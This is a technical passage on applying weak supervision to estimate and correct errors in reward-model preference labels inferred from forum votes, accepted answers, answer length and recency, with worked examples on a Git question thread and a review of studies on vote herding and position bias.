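# Estimating and correcting the error in preferences inferred from votes, acceptance, length and recency

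## Inferred preferences and the idea of weak supervision

Developers train language models partly on preferences, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Usually a person reads both responses and picks one. The makers of many large datasets instead use records that a website already holds, such as vote counts, to infer which response people would have picked. These labels cost almost nothing, but some are wrong. Weak supervision is a body of statistical theory for learning from several unreliable sources of labels at once. Under some conditions, it can estimate how often each source errs without anyone checking a label by hand.

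Suppose a programmer uses Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and asks on a question-and-answer site how to undo her last commit without losing her work. Answer A arrives within the hour and covers the command, its variants and what to do if colleagues have already downloaded the commit, in 400 words. Answer B arrives the next day and has one command and one sentence of explanation. A year later A has 48 votes and B has 12, but the asker has marked B as accepted, which on this site signals that it solved her problem.

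Four recorded facts could now be used in place of a judgment. Votes point to A, and so does length if longer answers tend to be more thorough. Acceptance points to B, and so does recency if later answers tend to improve on earlier ones. A developer who builds a dataset from votes alone will train a model to prefer A, while using acceptance alone will train it to prefer B. Counting all four signals equally gives a tie.

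### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which is labeled better than the other. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that training method, that even when both responses are wrong, a model can still learn from the comparison if the one labeled better really is better.

Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, typically a language model with an added output that gives each response a single number, its score. They then train the assistant itself to write responses that score highly. The step from comparisons to scores comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that goes with the textbook, describes as the backbone of reward modeling. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score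 $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{worse}} - r_{\text{better}}})$, where the label determines which answer counts as "better" and which as "worse". The formula doesn't allow for wrong labels. Suppose B really is the better answer to the Git question and the model already scores it two points above A. If the label marks B as better, the penalty is 0.13. If the label comes from the vote count and marks A as better, the penalty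 is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

### Why developers infer labels

Human annotation is expensive. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one piece of human preference data costs one to ten dollars or more per prompt. A typical contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars, according to Lambert's lecture on preference data, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches. Few outsiders can reuse the data, because as of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected.

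Forum users have already made millions of implicit comparisons by voting on posts and accepting answers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built 5.8 million training pairs from votes and acceptance on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They added 1.1 million pairs from votes on Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism. By comparison, one of the paper's human-ranked datasets, made of paired summaries, supplied 64,000 training pairs. At Lambert's prices, annotating as many pairs as Stack Exchange supplied would cost between $6 million and $58 million.

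Askell and colleagues trained first on the inferred labels and then on smaller, more carefully labeled sets, so the second stage had a chance to correct some of the errors learned in the first. A developer with no second stage has more reason to worry about the error rate of the inferred labels.

Cost alone is a weaker argument for metadata than it was in 2021, because a language model can now label a pair for less than a cent, by Lambert's estimate. Labeling with models has become the default in much of the field. But those labels reflect the model's own tendencies, whereas votes and accepted answers record human choices. Lambert also notes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. This free data is therefore worth having if its errors are manageable.

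### Labeling functions and the label model

Weak supervision starts by turning each unreliable source into a small program. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, gave the program its standard form: a labeling function looks at an example and outputs +1, −1 or 0. Applied to preference pairs, +1 means that the first response is better, −1 that the second is, and 0 that the function abstains. Abstention matters because many signals are silent on many pairs. If the asker accepted neither answer, a function based on acceptance has nothing to go on and should output 0. For the Git question, with A listed first, votes and length give +1 while acceptance and recency give −1. (Real datasets use more elaborate rules, with thresholds and combined scores.)

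The theory assumes that each pair has an unobserved true label, called the latent preference. Each function's output estimates this label with some error. A function's accuracy is the probability that its output matches the latent preference when it does not abstain, and its coverage is the share of pairs on which it outputs something other than 0.

The label model is a statistical model that estimates the accuracy of each function from the whole table of outputs, chiefly from how often the functions agree, and then combines the outputs on each pair into a probability that A is better. In the simplest version, the functions err independently given the latent preference, and each response is equally likely beforehand to be the better one. The odds that A is better are then the product of one factor per function. A function with accuracy $a$ contributes $a/(1-a)$ if it points to A, $(1-a)/a$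 if it points to B, and 1 if it abstains.

Take invented accuracies of 70% for votes, 65% for acceptance and 58% for length, and let recency be a coin toss at 50%. For the Git question the odds in favor of A are

$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times \frac{0.58}{0.42} \times \frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 1.74$$

or a probability of 63%. The tie has gone, because votes count for more than acceptance and recency counts for nothing. The answer is also usefully modest: the pair enters the training data as a 63% preference for A instead of a certainty.

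Counting every source equally can cause much worse problems than ties. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case where one source is nearly always right and all the others are close to random. In a majority vote, the others outvote the accurate source. A label model that has learned each source's accuracy avoids this by giving the near-random ones almost no weight.

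The last step is to train an ordinary model, here the reward model, on the probabilistic labels. The label model already estimates the preference in every pair, but it relies on votes and acceptance marks, which a response that an assistant has just written doesn't have. The reward model is therefore trained to predict preferences from the text.

### From clinical records to Snorkel

The central idea predates machine learning's need for large datasets. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when no one can look up the true answers. They started from patient records, where clinicians who assess the same patient may write down different answers. Their model gives each observer a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true answer and recorded answer, and fits all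 the tables together by an iterative procedure they called "slow but sure".

Decades later, the same problem arose with paid online workers in place of clinicians, and researchers used the same model. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse of the field but acknowledges that it simplifies reality. The model assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the true label, one annotator's mistake provides no information about another's. This assumption is more plausible for two strangers working alone than for two numbers on the same web page.

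In data programming, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues replaced the annotators with programs called labeling functions. When these functions err independently, the model is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model, but crowdsourcing theory had dealt with many workers who each label a few items, while data programming uses a few functions that each label a large part of the dataset. For this setting, Ratner and colleagues proved that, with a fixed set of functions, the error of the trained model shrinks as the *unlabeled* data grow, at the same rate at which ordinary training improves with labeled data. The proof assumes that the model describes the data correctly. For simplicity, it also assumes accuracies between 80% and 90%, a range they call arbitrary but roughly in line with the functions their users wrote. A rule written specifically for labeling may well reach 80%, but a vote count was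 never designed as a label, and even the invented 70% above may be too high.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built at Stanford that turned the idea into a working tool. Users write labeling functions, the software fits the label model, and users then train any model they choose on the resulting probabilities. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labeling, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than after seven hours of hand labeling. Across the deployments and public datasets tested, Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labeled sets. The longer journal version (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) reports that the label model improved results by 5.81% over combining the functions without weights. It also notes that only the training set went without hand labels,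 since users kept a small labeled set for development and another for testing.

Most of that evidence comes from tasks with a factual answer, such as whether a sentence in a medical paper asserts that a chemical causes a disease. Developers turn to preferences, by contrast, when there is no right answer, according to Lambert, whose example is a choice between two short poems about a goldfish. In a statistical survey of the method, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the feedback behind reward models as noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that when one response scores one point higher than another, 27 in 100 judgments will favor the lower-scoring response even if nobody makes a mistake. The latent preference is therefore partly a simplification. It is safest to read it as the label that most careful readers would give, and for some pairs there may hardly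 be such a label.

Shin and colleagues set the closest precedent by extending the label model from yes-or-no labels to other kinds, including rankings. On two real ranking tasks, five weak sources gave better results than conventional training on a smaller number of true labels. This is encouraging, though a ranking of several items has more internal structure than a single pair.

### What the theory would have to deliver

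It must be established whether the accuracy of votes, acceptance, length and recency can be estimated from those signals alone, with no annotated pairs, and whether a reward model trained with the estimates is better than one trained on the raw labels. Success at the first does not guarantee the second, because knowing that votes are right 70% of the time does not reveal which pairs they get wrong. Even on the kinds of tasks Snorkel was built for, the gain from estimating accuracies varies, and Ratner and colleagues worked out conditions under which a simple majority vote does just as well.

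The effect of label errors depends heavily on whether they are random or systematic, which a single accuracy figure does not show. Suppose the longer answer is better in 58% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer answer is 58% accurate. A second signal is also 58% accurate, but its errors fall on pairs at random. Among the pairs where the shorter answer is better, the second signal still picks the shorter answer 58% of the time. With 100 such pairs, there is roughly a 4% chance that most of its labels are wrong, and with 1,000 the chance is less than one in a million. Random error therefore shrinks the score differences that a reward model learns, but with enough data the model still ranks the answers correctly. The length rule mislabels every one of these pairs, so adding more of them would only strengthen the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

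Lambert reports a rule of thumb from debates about human and AI labels: human data have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Labels inferred from length or recency contain no noise, because the same two answers always give the same label, so every error is systematic. Labels inferred from votes or acceptance presumably contain both noise and bias.

Some evidence suggests that reward models pick up such shortcuts. When Askell and colleagues trained a model on Reddit votes with the preference penalty alone, it transferred poorly to other tasks. Adding a second objective, imitation of the better text in each pair, largely fixed the problem. They hypothesized, but did not directly test, that the first model had relied on "trivial" features such as length and word frequency. Such reliance would be expected if part of the error in votes correlates with features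 that a model can detect in the text.

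## Writing each signal as a labeling function

A signal such as "votes" becomes a labeling function only when someone decides how large a lead counts as a preference and what to do when the lead is smaller. Dataset builders have made these decisions differently, and the choice can reverse the label on a pair. To compare the rules, suppose the Git question from the previous section receives a third answer, C, eight months later. At the end of the first year, the thread has these invented records:

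| Answer | Time after the question | Net votes | Accepted | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 minutes | 48 | no | 400 |
| B | 1 day | 12 | yes | 25 |
| C | 8 months | 15 | no | 180 |

Three answers make three pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C. The labels below follow that order, so +1 on B and C means B is better.

### Votes

The most permissive rule labels the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred and abstains only on ties. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Stack Exchange, with a small bonus for accepted answers, and obtained about 15 million pairs. The rule still leaves much of the site unused, because most posts have only one reply, which can't form a pair, and many replies have no upvotes, so ties are common.

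Askell and colleagues compressed the counts first. Each Stack Exchange answer gets the score

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with a score of −1 if the vote count is negative. They then sampled two answers with different scores and skipped any question that had no such pair. The logarithm makes the ratio of the votes matter more than the difference. Leaving acceptance aside, any count from 11 to 21 gets a score of 4, and any count from 22 to 44 gets a 5. The rounding has an odd side effect: the rule abstains on 21 votes against 11, but gives a label for 11 against 10. For Reddit, they simply preferred the comment with more upvotes, within a list of subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they considered high in quality.

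A threshold on the ratio itself avoids this quirk. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) kept 905,000 Stack Exchange posts on which at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. The posts have about 3.4 answers each, enough for roughly four million pairs. Because the threshold applies to posts, a qualifying post can still yield a pair of answers with 15 and 12 votes, a difference of only 25%. A labeling function would more naturally apply the 30% threshold to each pair and abstain below it.

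Rosset and colleagues also used the size of the lead in training, penalizing their model unless it scored the better answer above the worse one by at least the base-10 logarithm of the vote ratio. That margin is 0.60 for 48 votes against 12, but only 0.10 for 15 against 12. A labeling function discards this information because it outputs the same ±1 in both cases. A developer can recover some of it by writing two vote functions, one for pairs where the leader has at least twice the votes and one for smaller leads, so that the label model can estimate a separate accuracy for each.

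All these rules compare counts that built up over different lengths of time, and an answer that more people have seen has had more chances to collect votes. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues addressed this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), built from Reddit. They label a comment as preferred only if it has the higher score *and* appeared no earlier than the other. When the earlier comment has the higher score, its lead may come from visibility, so the rule abstains. (One line of the dataset's documentation reverses the order, but the explanation and the data fields match the rule given here.) The post must also have a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2. A Reddit comment starts at 1, so each comment must have at least one more upvote than downvotes.

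The time condition removes more than half of all pairs. It would remove exactly half if the order of posting had no effect on votes, but early comments tend to score higher. SHP has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, and a successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has between one and ten million pairs. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) combined the time condition with a requirement that the preferred comment have at least twice the votes, and still gathered 1.37 million training pairs by drawing on 187 subreddits.

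Without any bonus for acceptance, the rules label the Git thread as follows:

| Vote rule | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in votes | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Different scores after logarithm and rounding | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| At least 30% more votes | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| More votes and posted later | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| At least twice the votes and posted later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strictest rule in the table labels no pairs in this thread, and some researchers have used even stricter rules. *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) paired the top 2% of comments on a mental health forum with the bottom 15% and required a gap of at least 15 points. It started with more than 310,000 comments and ended with 4,390 preference pairs, including some in which a model wrote the worse response.

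Requiring a larger lead makes sense if larger leads are more reliable, but the evidence on this is mixed. The Stanford documentation recommends training on pairs with at least a twofold lead, whereas Wang and colleagues found similar benchmark results for leads of one or two votes and leads of eleven or more. The choice matters less with weak supervision, because a pair on which the vote function abstains can stay in the table and get its label from other functions. The published datasets drop such pairs, so the vote function covers 100% of the pairs that remain, and its estimated accuracy on them may not hold for the dropped pairs.

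### Acceptance

The acceptance function outputs +1 if the asker accepted the first answer, −1 if she accepted the second, and 0 if she accepted neither. It can never compare two answers that both lost. In a thread with $n$ answers, one of them accepted, the accepted answer belongs to $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the function's coverage is

$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}$$

Acceptance covers 67% of answer pairs in a thread with three answers but only 20% in a thread with ten, and threads without an accepted answer lower the average further. Votes tend to be plentiful on busy threads, where acceptance covers the smallest share of pairs.

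The acceptance mark records one person's choice. The asker knows her problem better than any voter and may have tried the answer, but she can only choose among answers that exist when she decides. If she accepted B on the second day, she did not reject C, which was posted eight months later. Where the data include the acceptance date, the rule can abstain on answers posted afterwards. The rest of this section uses a simpler version that ignores the date.

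Cursor, a code editor, uses a model to predict a programmer's next edit and suggest it to her, and she can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, the model earns a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 25%. The programmer compares one suggestion with continuing to type, so her decision does not rank one response above another.

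It is also unclear when a user has made a decision. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding assistant that records a rejection whenever the user makes another edit or fails to press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still reading a long suggestion. Pilot tests for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) showed that users who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds consistently did so without reading it. A labeling function for code should abstain in both cases and count a rejection only when someone actively dismissed a suggestion after having time to read it.

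Programmers also differ in how readily they accept suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to be ones shown to developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier suggestions. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), a developer's recent acceptances were the strongest predictor of the next one, and *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) attributes many selections and rejections to personal preference. If a dataset pairs a suggestion that an easygoing programmer accepted with one that a demanding programmer rejected, the label partly reflects the difference between the programmers. On a question-and-answer site, the same person chooses among the answers to a question, so her general readiness to accept cancels out,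 but her particular tastes still affect the label.

Reaction buttons in chat products are far sparser. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI assistant can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one. They labeled every other reply 0, meaning a negative example rather than an abstention, and raised the share of positive examples to 10% of a million-example dataset. Treating a missing heart as disapproval gives full coverage, but most users who leave no heart have probably not judged the reply. A labeling function that compared two replies to the same prompt and abstained when neither had a heart would cover about 0.2% of pairs, assuming each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of getting one.

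Reactions also depend on when in a conversation a reply appears. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in everyday use, found that users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and react only to the final answer. Many thumbs-ups also come at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. A function that uses reactions should therefore compare replies only at the same point in a conversation. Even then, it captures one user's approval at that moment, and according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), users can approve of exchanges that risk disempowering them.

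### Length

The length function outputs +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if the second is. The unit of length can matter. In the Git thread, for example, a long listing of terminal output would add hundreds of words without adding any explanation. A small threshold, such as 10%, makes the function abstain on near-ties. Coverage is still close to 100%, because two people rarely write answers of almost equal length.

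Unlike votes and acceptance, length is a property of the text and does not record a reader's choice. To infer preference from it, the developer has to assume that longer answers tend to be better. Wang and colleagues support this assumption by reasoning that a longer reply usually took more effort, and they found a weak positive correlation between length and upvotes on Stack Exchange. Rosset and colleagues included length as a baseline in a test on pairs of answers from a web-browsing language model, and human annotators preferred the longer answer in 56.7% of cases. The preferred answers averaged 137 words and the others 127, so the test provides little evidence about a pair such as A and B, where one answer is sixteen times as long as the other.

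*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a reward model that uses a reader's mouse movements and gaze alongside features of the text. The behavioral features carried much more weight than length, which is often the most important feature in standard reward models. Mouse movements and gaze are more closely related to a reader's judgment than length is, but a website has to record them while the person reads. Length can be measured for any text, including old forum posts and new assistant responses.

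A developer who distrusts length as a source of labels can use it as a filter. Kumar and colleagues discarded pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, so that extreme differences in length could not drive the vote labels. A vote function can instead apply the same test and abstain on those pairs, so that other functions can still label them.

### Recency

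A developer might assume that a later edit of a text improves on the earlier version, that a newer answer is more up to date, or only that an older answer has had longer to collect votes. These assumptions are easy to confuse because all three use the same timestamp.

The assumption about edits suits Wikipedia, where each editor starts from the previous version and presumably means to improve it. But a rule that always labels the later version as better produces contradictory labels when an edit is reverted. Suppose version 1 of a paragraph is accurate, a vandal replaces it with a joke in version 2, and another editor restores the original text as version 3. The rule labels the joke as better than the original, and then the original as better than the joke, so the dataset contains the same pair with opposite labels.

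Askell and colleagues avoided this by using only edits whose comments mark them as reverts of suspected vandalism, and by labeling the restored text as better. They made a separate pair for each section of the page that the edit changed. The preference comes from the editor's comment, and the timestamp only shows which version came before the revert. The rule abstains on every ordinary correction or improvement. A broader rule could also prefer an ordinary edit to the version before it if the edit had survived for some months without a revert.

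On a forum, a later answer is usually not a revision of an earlier one. Its author may not even have read the others. The case for preferring it is that facts change: commands acquire new options, laws change and links stop working. This argument applies to a question about current software much more than to one about a mathematical proof. A sensible function would therefore abstain outside fast-changing topics, and also when two answers are close together in time. It should use the date of the last substantial edit where there is one, since an old answer that its author updated last week may be the most current in the thread. For the Git question, take a threshold of six months. Recency then prefers C to both A and B, but abstains on A and B, which are a day apart. (The cruder version of the rule in the previous section preferred B to A.)

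Time produces no label of its own when it is used only to control for exposure. Stanford's rule uses the order of posting to decide whether the vote count is informative enough to produce a label, and does not treat a comment as better because it was posted later.

In every SHP pair with different posting times, the preferred comment is the later one, because the dataset's filtering rule removed the rest. If a developer mistook this for a recency signal and added a labeling function that prefers the later comment, the function would agree with the vote labels essentially every time. A label model that estimates accuracy from agreement would then rate both the vote and recency functions as nearly perfect, although their agreement comes entirely from how the dataset was built.

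### All four functions on one thread

For the full table, let votes require a 30% lead, length a 10% difference and recency a gap of six months:

| Function | A and B | A and C | B and C | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Acceptance | −1 | 0 | +1 | 2 of 3 |
| Length | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 of 3 |
| Recency | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 of 3 |

The label model receives only this table of outputs, not the text of the answers or the vote counts behind the labels. With the accuracies assumed earlier (70% for votes, 65% for acceptance, 58% for length and 50% for recency), the probability that the first answer is better is 63% for A and B, 76% for A and C, and 57% for B and C. A dataset that required a clear lead in votes would omit the last pair.

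Coverage also limits how much the label model can learn about the functions, because two functions can agree or disagree only where both output a label. Here, votes and acceptance overlap only on the pair A and B, and they disagree on it. In a dataset of a million pairs, if votes covered 60% and acceptance independently covered 20%, they would overlap on about 12%, which would still leave 120,000 pairs for comparing them. A strict vote threshold combined with long threads could make the overlap much smaller.

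The three pairs are also not independent observations, since a single click by the asker produced two of the labels in the acceptance row. This problem grows with the length of the thread. Stanford collected up to 50 comments per post, which can form 1,225 pairs, and advises limiting the number of pairs from any one post. Kumar and colleagues allow at most five per thread. The order within each pair should also be random, as it is in the Stanford data. If the answer with more votes always came first, the vote function would output only +1 or 0, which would violate the label model's starting assumption that either response is equally likely to be better.

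### Why acceptance needs its own function

Both large Stack Exchange datasets combine acceptance with votes before making pairs, but they weight acceptance differently. Askell and colleagues add one point for acceptance on the logarithmic scale, about the same as doubling an answer's votes. Wang and colleagues count acceptance as one extra upvote. The two rules give opposite labels for B and C. Under the logarithmic rule, B has 4 + 1 = 5 points and C has 4, so B is better. Under the extra-upvote rule, B has 12 + 1 = 13 votes and C has 15, so C is better.

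This is a reasonable shortcut to a single ranking of answers, but it fixes the relative weight of votes and acceptance before any estimation begins, which causes problems for anyone who wants to know how reliable each signal is.

On A and B, both rules give +1, and the asker's preference for B disappears from the data. With the same accuracies as above, and counting only these two signals, the odds that A is better are

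$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 1.26$$

or a probability of 56%. Had the asker accepted A as well, the probability would be 81%. The merged function outputs +1 in both cases, so the label model can't distinguish a pair on which the two signals conflict from one on which they agree.

The accuracy of a merged function is also hard to interpret. Under the one-vote rule, acceptance almost never changes the result between answers with dozens of votes, but it decides the label when two answers have equal votes. The function therefore mostly reflects acceptance on questions with few votes and votes on questions with many, and its overall accuracy depends on the dataset's mix of the two. An estimate from a busy site such as Stack Overflow might not hold for a small one.

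Merging also removes evidence that the label model needs. Four separate functions provide six pairwise agreement rates. Merging votes and acceptance leaves three functions and only three rates, and the rate at which voters and askers agree is lost. Adding a separate acceptance function next to the merged score doesn't solve the problem, because the same click would then enter the table twice and the two functions would tend to err together whenever the asker chose badly. The developer has to return to the original records, which Stack Exchange publishes, and compute votes and acceptance separately.

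## Why the signals err

The readers who gave A its 48 votes were voting on answers they happened to see, and nobody asked them whether A was better than B. What they saw depended on when each answer appeared, how the site ordered the page and what earlier readers had done. Which answer the asker accepted, how long an answer is and when it was posted also depend partly on things that have little to do with quality.

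Chance is one such cause. If B and C were equally good, and each of their 27 votes was equally likely to go to either, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur 70% of the time, so C's lead is almost no evidence that C is better. Chance is a poor explanation for A's 48 to 12 lead over B, since equally good answers would produce a split that uneven only about three times in a million. Something else favored A, though not necessarily its quality.

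### Earlier votes

A comment with a high score tends to gain more votes, either because it is good or because readers follow the score. To separate the two explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an initial up-vote, an initial down-vote or, in the control group, no vote. Readers viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*. The comments in the three groups were equally good on average, so later differences came from that first vote.

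The artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up, MIT News reports. It raised the average final rating by 25% and the chance of a very high rating by 30%. The down-vote had little lasting effect, because up-votes from readers correcting it outweighed the extra criticism it attracted.

At least part of the up-vote's effect was a change in voters' opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his own website, explains that the team could check whether the up-vote had instead attracted friendlier voters because they observed the same users repeatedly. The artificial votes did attract more voting, but the team found little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter, and the share of up-votes changed within groups of users.

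An average gain of 25% from one vote is large compared with the thresholds in the previous section, where a lead of 30% was enough to label a pair. In the experiment, the extra votes were assigned at random, so the resulting errors would be noise. On an ordinary site, the first vote is more likely to go to the first answer or to a well-known author, so the error is systematic.

Herding also varied by topic. It appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The result for IT is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses votes from programming sites. *Culling the herd* (2016), a randomized experiment with likes on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that people herd less when they can judge quality for themselves. A programmer who has run the command in an answer can do so, although many voters presumably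 haven't run it.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They added their random vote up to an hour after a post or comment appeared, and recorded the score four days later with their own vote removed:

| Random vote | Effect on average final score of posts | Effect on average final score of comments |
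|---|---|---|
| Up-vote | +11% | no significant increase |
| Down-vote | −5% | −37% |

On comments, the down-vote did lasting damage and the up-vote did little, which is nearly the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found. The effect on comments matters more here because the Reddit datasets described earlier compare comments.

Comment order may explain part of the difference. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default displays only the top 200, while the earlier experiment, according to Glenski and Weninger, used a site that ordered comments by time alone. A down-voted comment on Reddit therefore sinks, and fewer readers see it and can correct the vote. But by the same reasoning an up-vote should have helped, so the explanation is incomplete. It is safer to conclude that one early vote can change the final score considerably than to apply either study's percentages to another site.

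### Position on the page

Exposure includes how many people saw a response and where on the page they saw it. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) used a natural experiment to study the effect of position on Hacker News, where users vote on technology links. An article enters the site's main ranking when its score passes a threshold, and its starting position depends partly on which other articles are there at that moment. Stoddard compared articles that entered with three up-votes within 30 minutes of submission. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for those that started on the third.

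Position can also matter among answers that everyone sees. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) describes a model with one parameter for people's tendency to pick the first answer and another for how often they guess at random. The model fits experimental data closely. Some invented numbers show how such habits can reverse a label. Suppose 20% of voters pick whichever answer is on top, 10% guess, and the other 70% read both answers, with 60% of these readers preferring B. If A is on top, it receives

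$$0.20 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10) + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.53$$

of the votes and wins, although most people who read both answers preferred B. If B is on top, it wins with 67%. More voters wouldn't correct the error, because the larger the total, the more reliably the top answer wins.

Exposure and opinion can also combine. Stoddard recounts an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who randomly assigned visitors to separate copies of a music site, each with its own download counts. A song could be a hit in one copy and almost ignored in another, though the best and worst songs fared more consistently. Krumme and colleagues later analyzed the data and found that the counts affected which songs people chose to play, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. In the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, by contrast, the crowd did influence people's judgment.

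### Evidence from Stack Exchange

Outside researchers can rarely randomize what users of a real site see. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) instead applies a method from economics to 1.9 million answers from three Stack Exchange sites, on English, mathematics and general computing (Super User).

Good answers gain votes both early and late, so an ordinary regression of later votes on early votes mixes the influence of early votes with the effect of quality. The two can be separated with an *instrument*, a variable that changes the suspected cause but has no other connection to the outcome. To test whether college raises earnings, economists have used the distance from a person's home to the nearest college as an instrument. Growing up near a college makes people more likely to attend and is assumed to affect their pay in no other way. If that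 assumption holds, a difference in pay between people who grew up near a college and people who grew up far from one is due to college and not to ability.

For early votes and position, Dev and colleagues used two instruments: how soon after the question an answer arrived, and whether it was the first, second or a later answer. An early answer has more time to collect the first votes, whatever its quality. They first predicted each answer's early votes and position from its timing, and then measured how later votes changed with the predicted values. With "early" defined as the first 5% of votes on a question's answers, the estimated effects were:

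| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

By these estimates, ordinary regression overstates the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Early votes would then account for roughly half of the apparent snowball effect, which is still a substantial influence. The other half would largely reflect better answers doing well throughout.

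Dev and colleagues studied reputation using the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered. Someone who happened to answer a widely read question collected more votes, and so more badges, than an equally able author who answered an obscure one. They found that gold badges raised the votes on an author's new answers by 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as ordinary regression suggested. The effect was about twice as large on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because the quality of an answer about English is more open to interpretation. An author's numerical reputation score had much less effect than badges.

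As Dev and colleagues acknowledge, no data can prove that an instrument affects the outcome through only one route. Other routes are easy to imagine here. An early answer has a better chance of acceptance, and acceptance can attract votes. Skilled authors may also be good at choosing questions that will become popular, in which case the popularity of their past questions partly measures ability.

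The position estimates are also hard to interpret. In the paper's worked example, position 1 is the top of the page, so a positive estimate would normally mean that answers lower down gain more later votes. Dev and colleagues interpret it as an advantage for answers at the top, which is correct only if they reversed the scale. Lower answers could plausibly gain more votes, because a fifth-place answer exists only where a question has at least five answers, and such questions probably attract more voters. The regression adjusts for the author's reputation but not for the question's popularity. The Hacker News comparison is therefore better evidence that a high position helps.

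### How much votes still reveal

None of this means that votes are mostly noise. Stoddard set out to measure how closely they follow quality, which he defined as the score an article would receive if the same number of people saw every article and nobody saw its score. He recorded votes on Hacker News and five subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. His model of the votes that article $i$ receives in one interval is

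$$\text{expected votes} = \exp\big(q_i + p_j + \beta_1 \cdot \text{age} + \beta_2 \cdot \log(\text{score})\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the article's quality and $p_j$ is the effect of its current position $j$. The other two terms allow for declining interest over time and for the influence of the visible score. Articles move up and down the page, so the model can compare how one article does in different positions and how different articles do in the same position. That separates $q_i$ from $p_j$.

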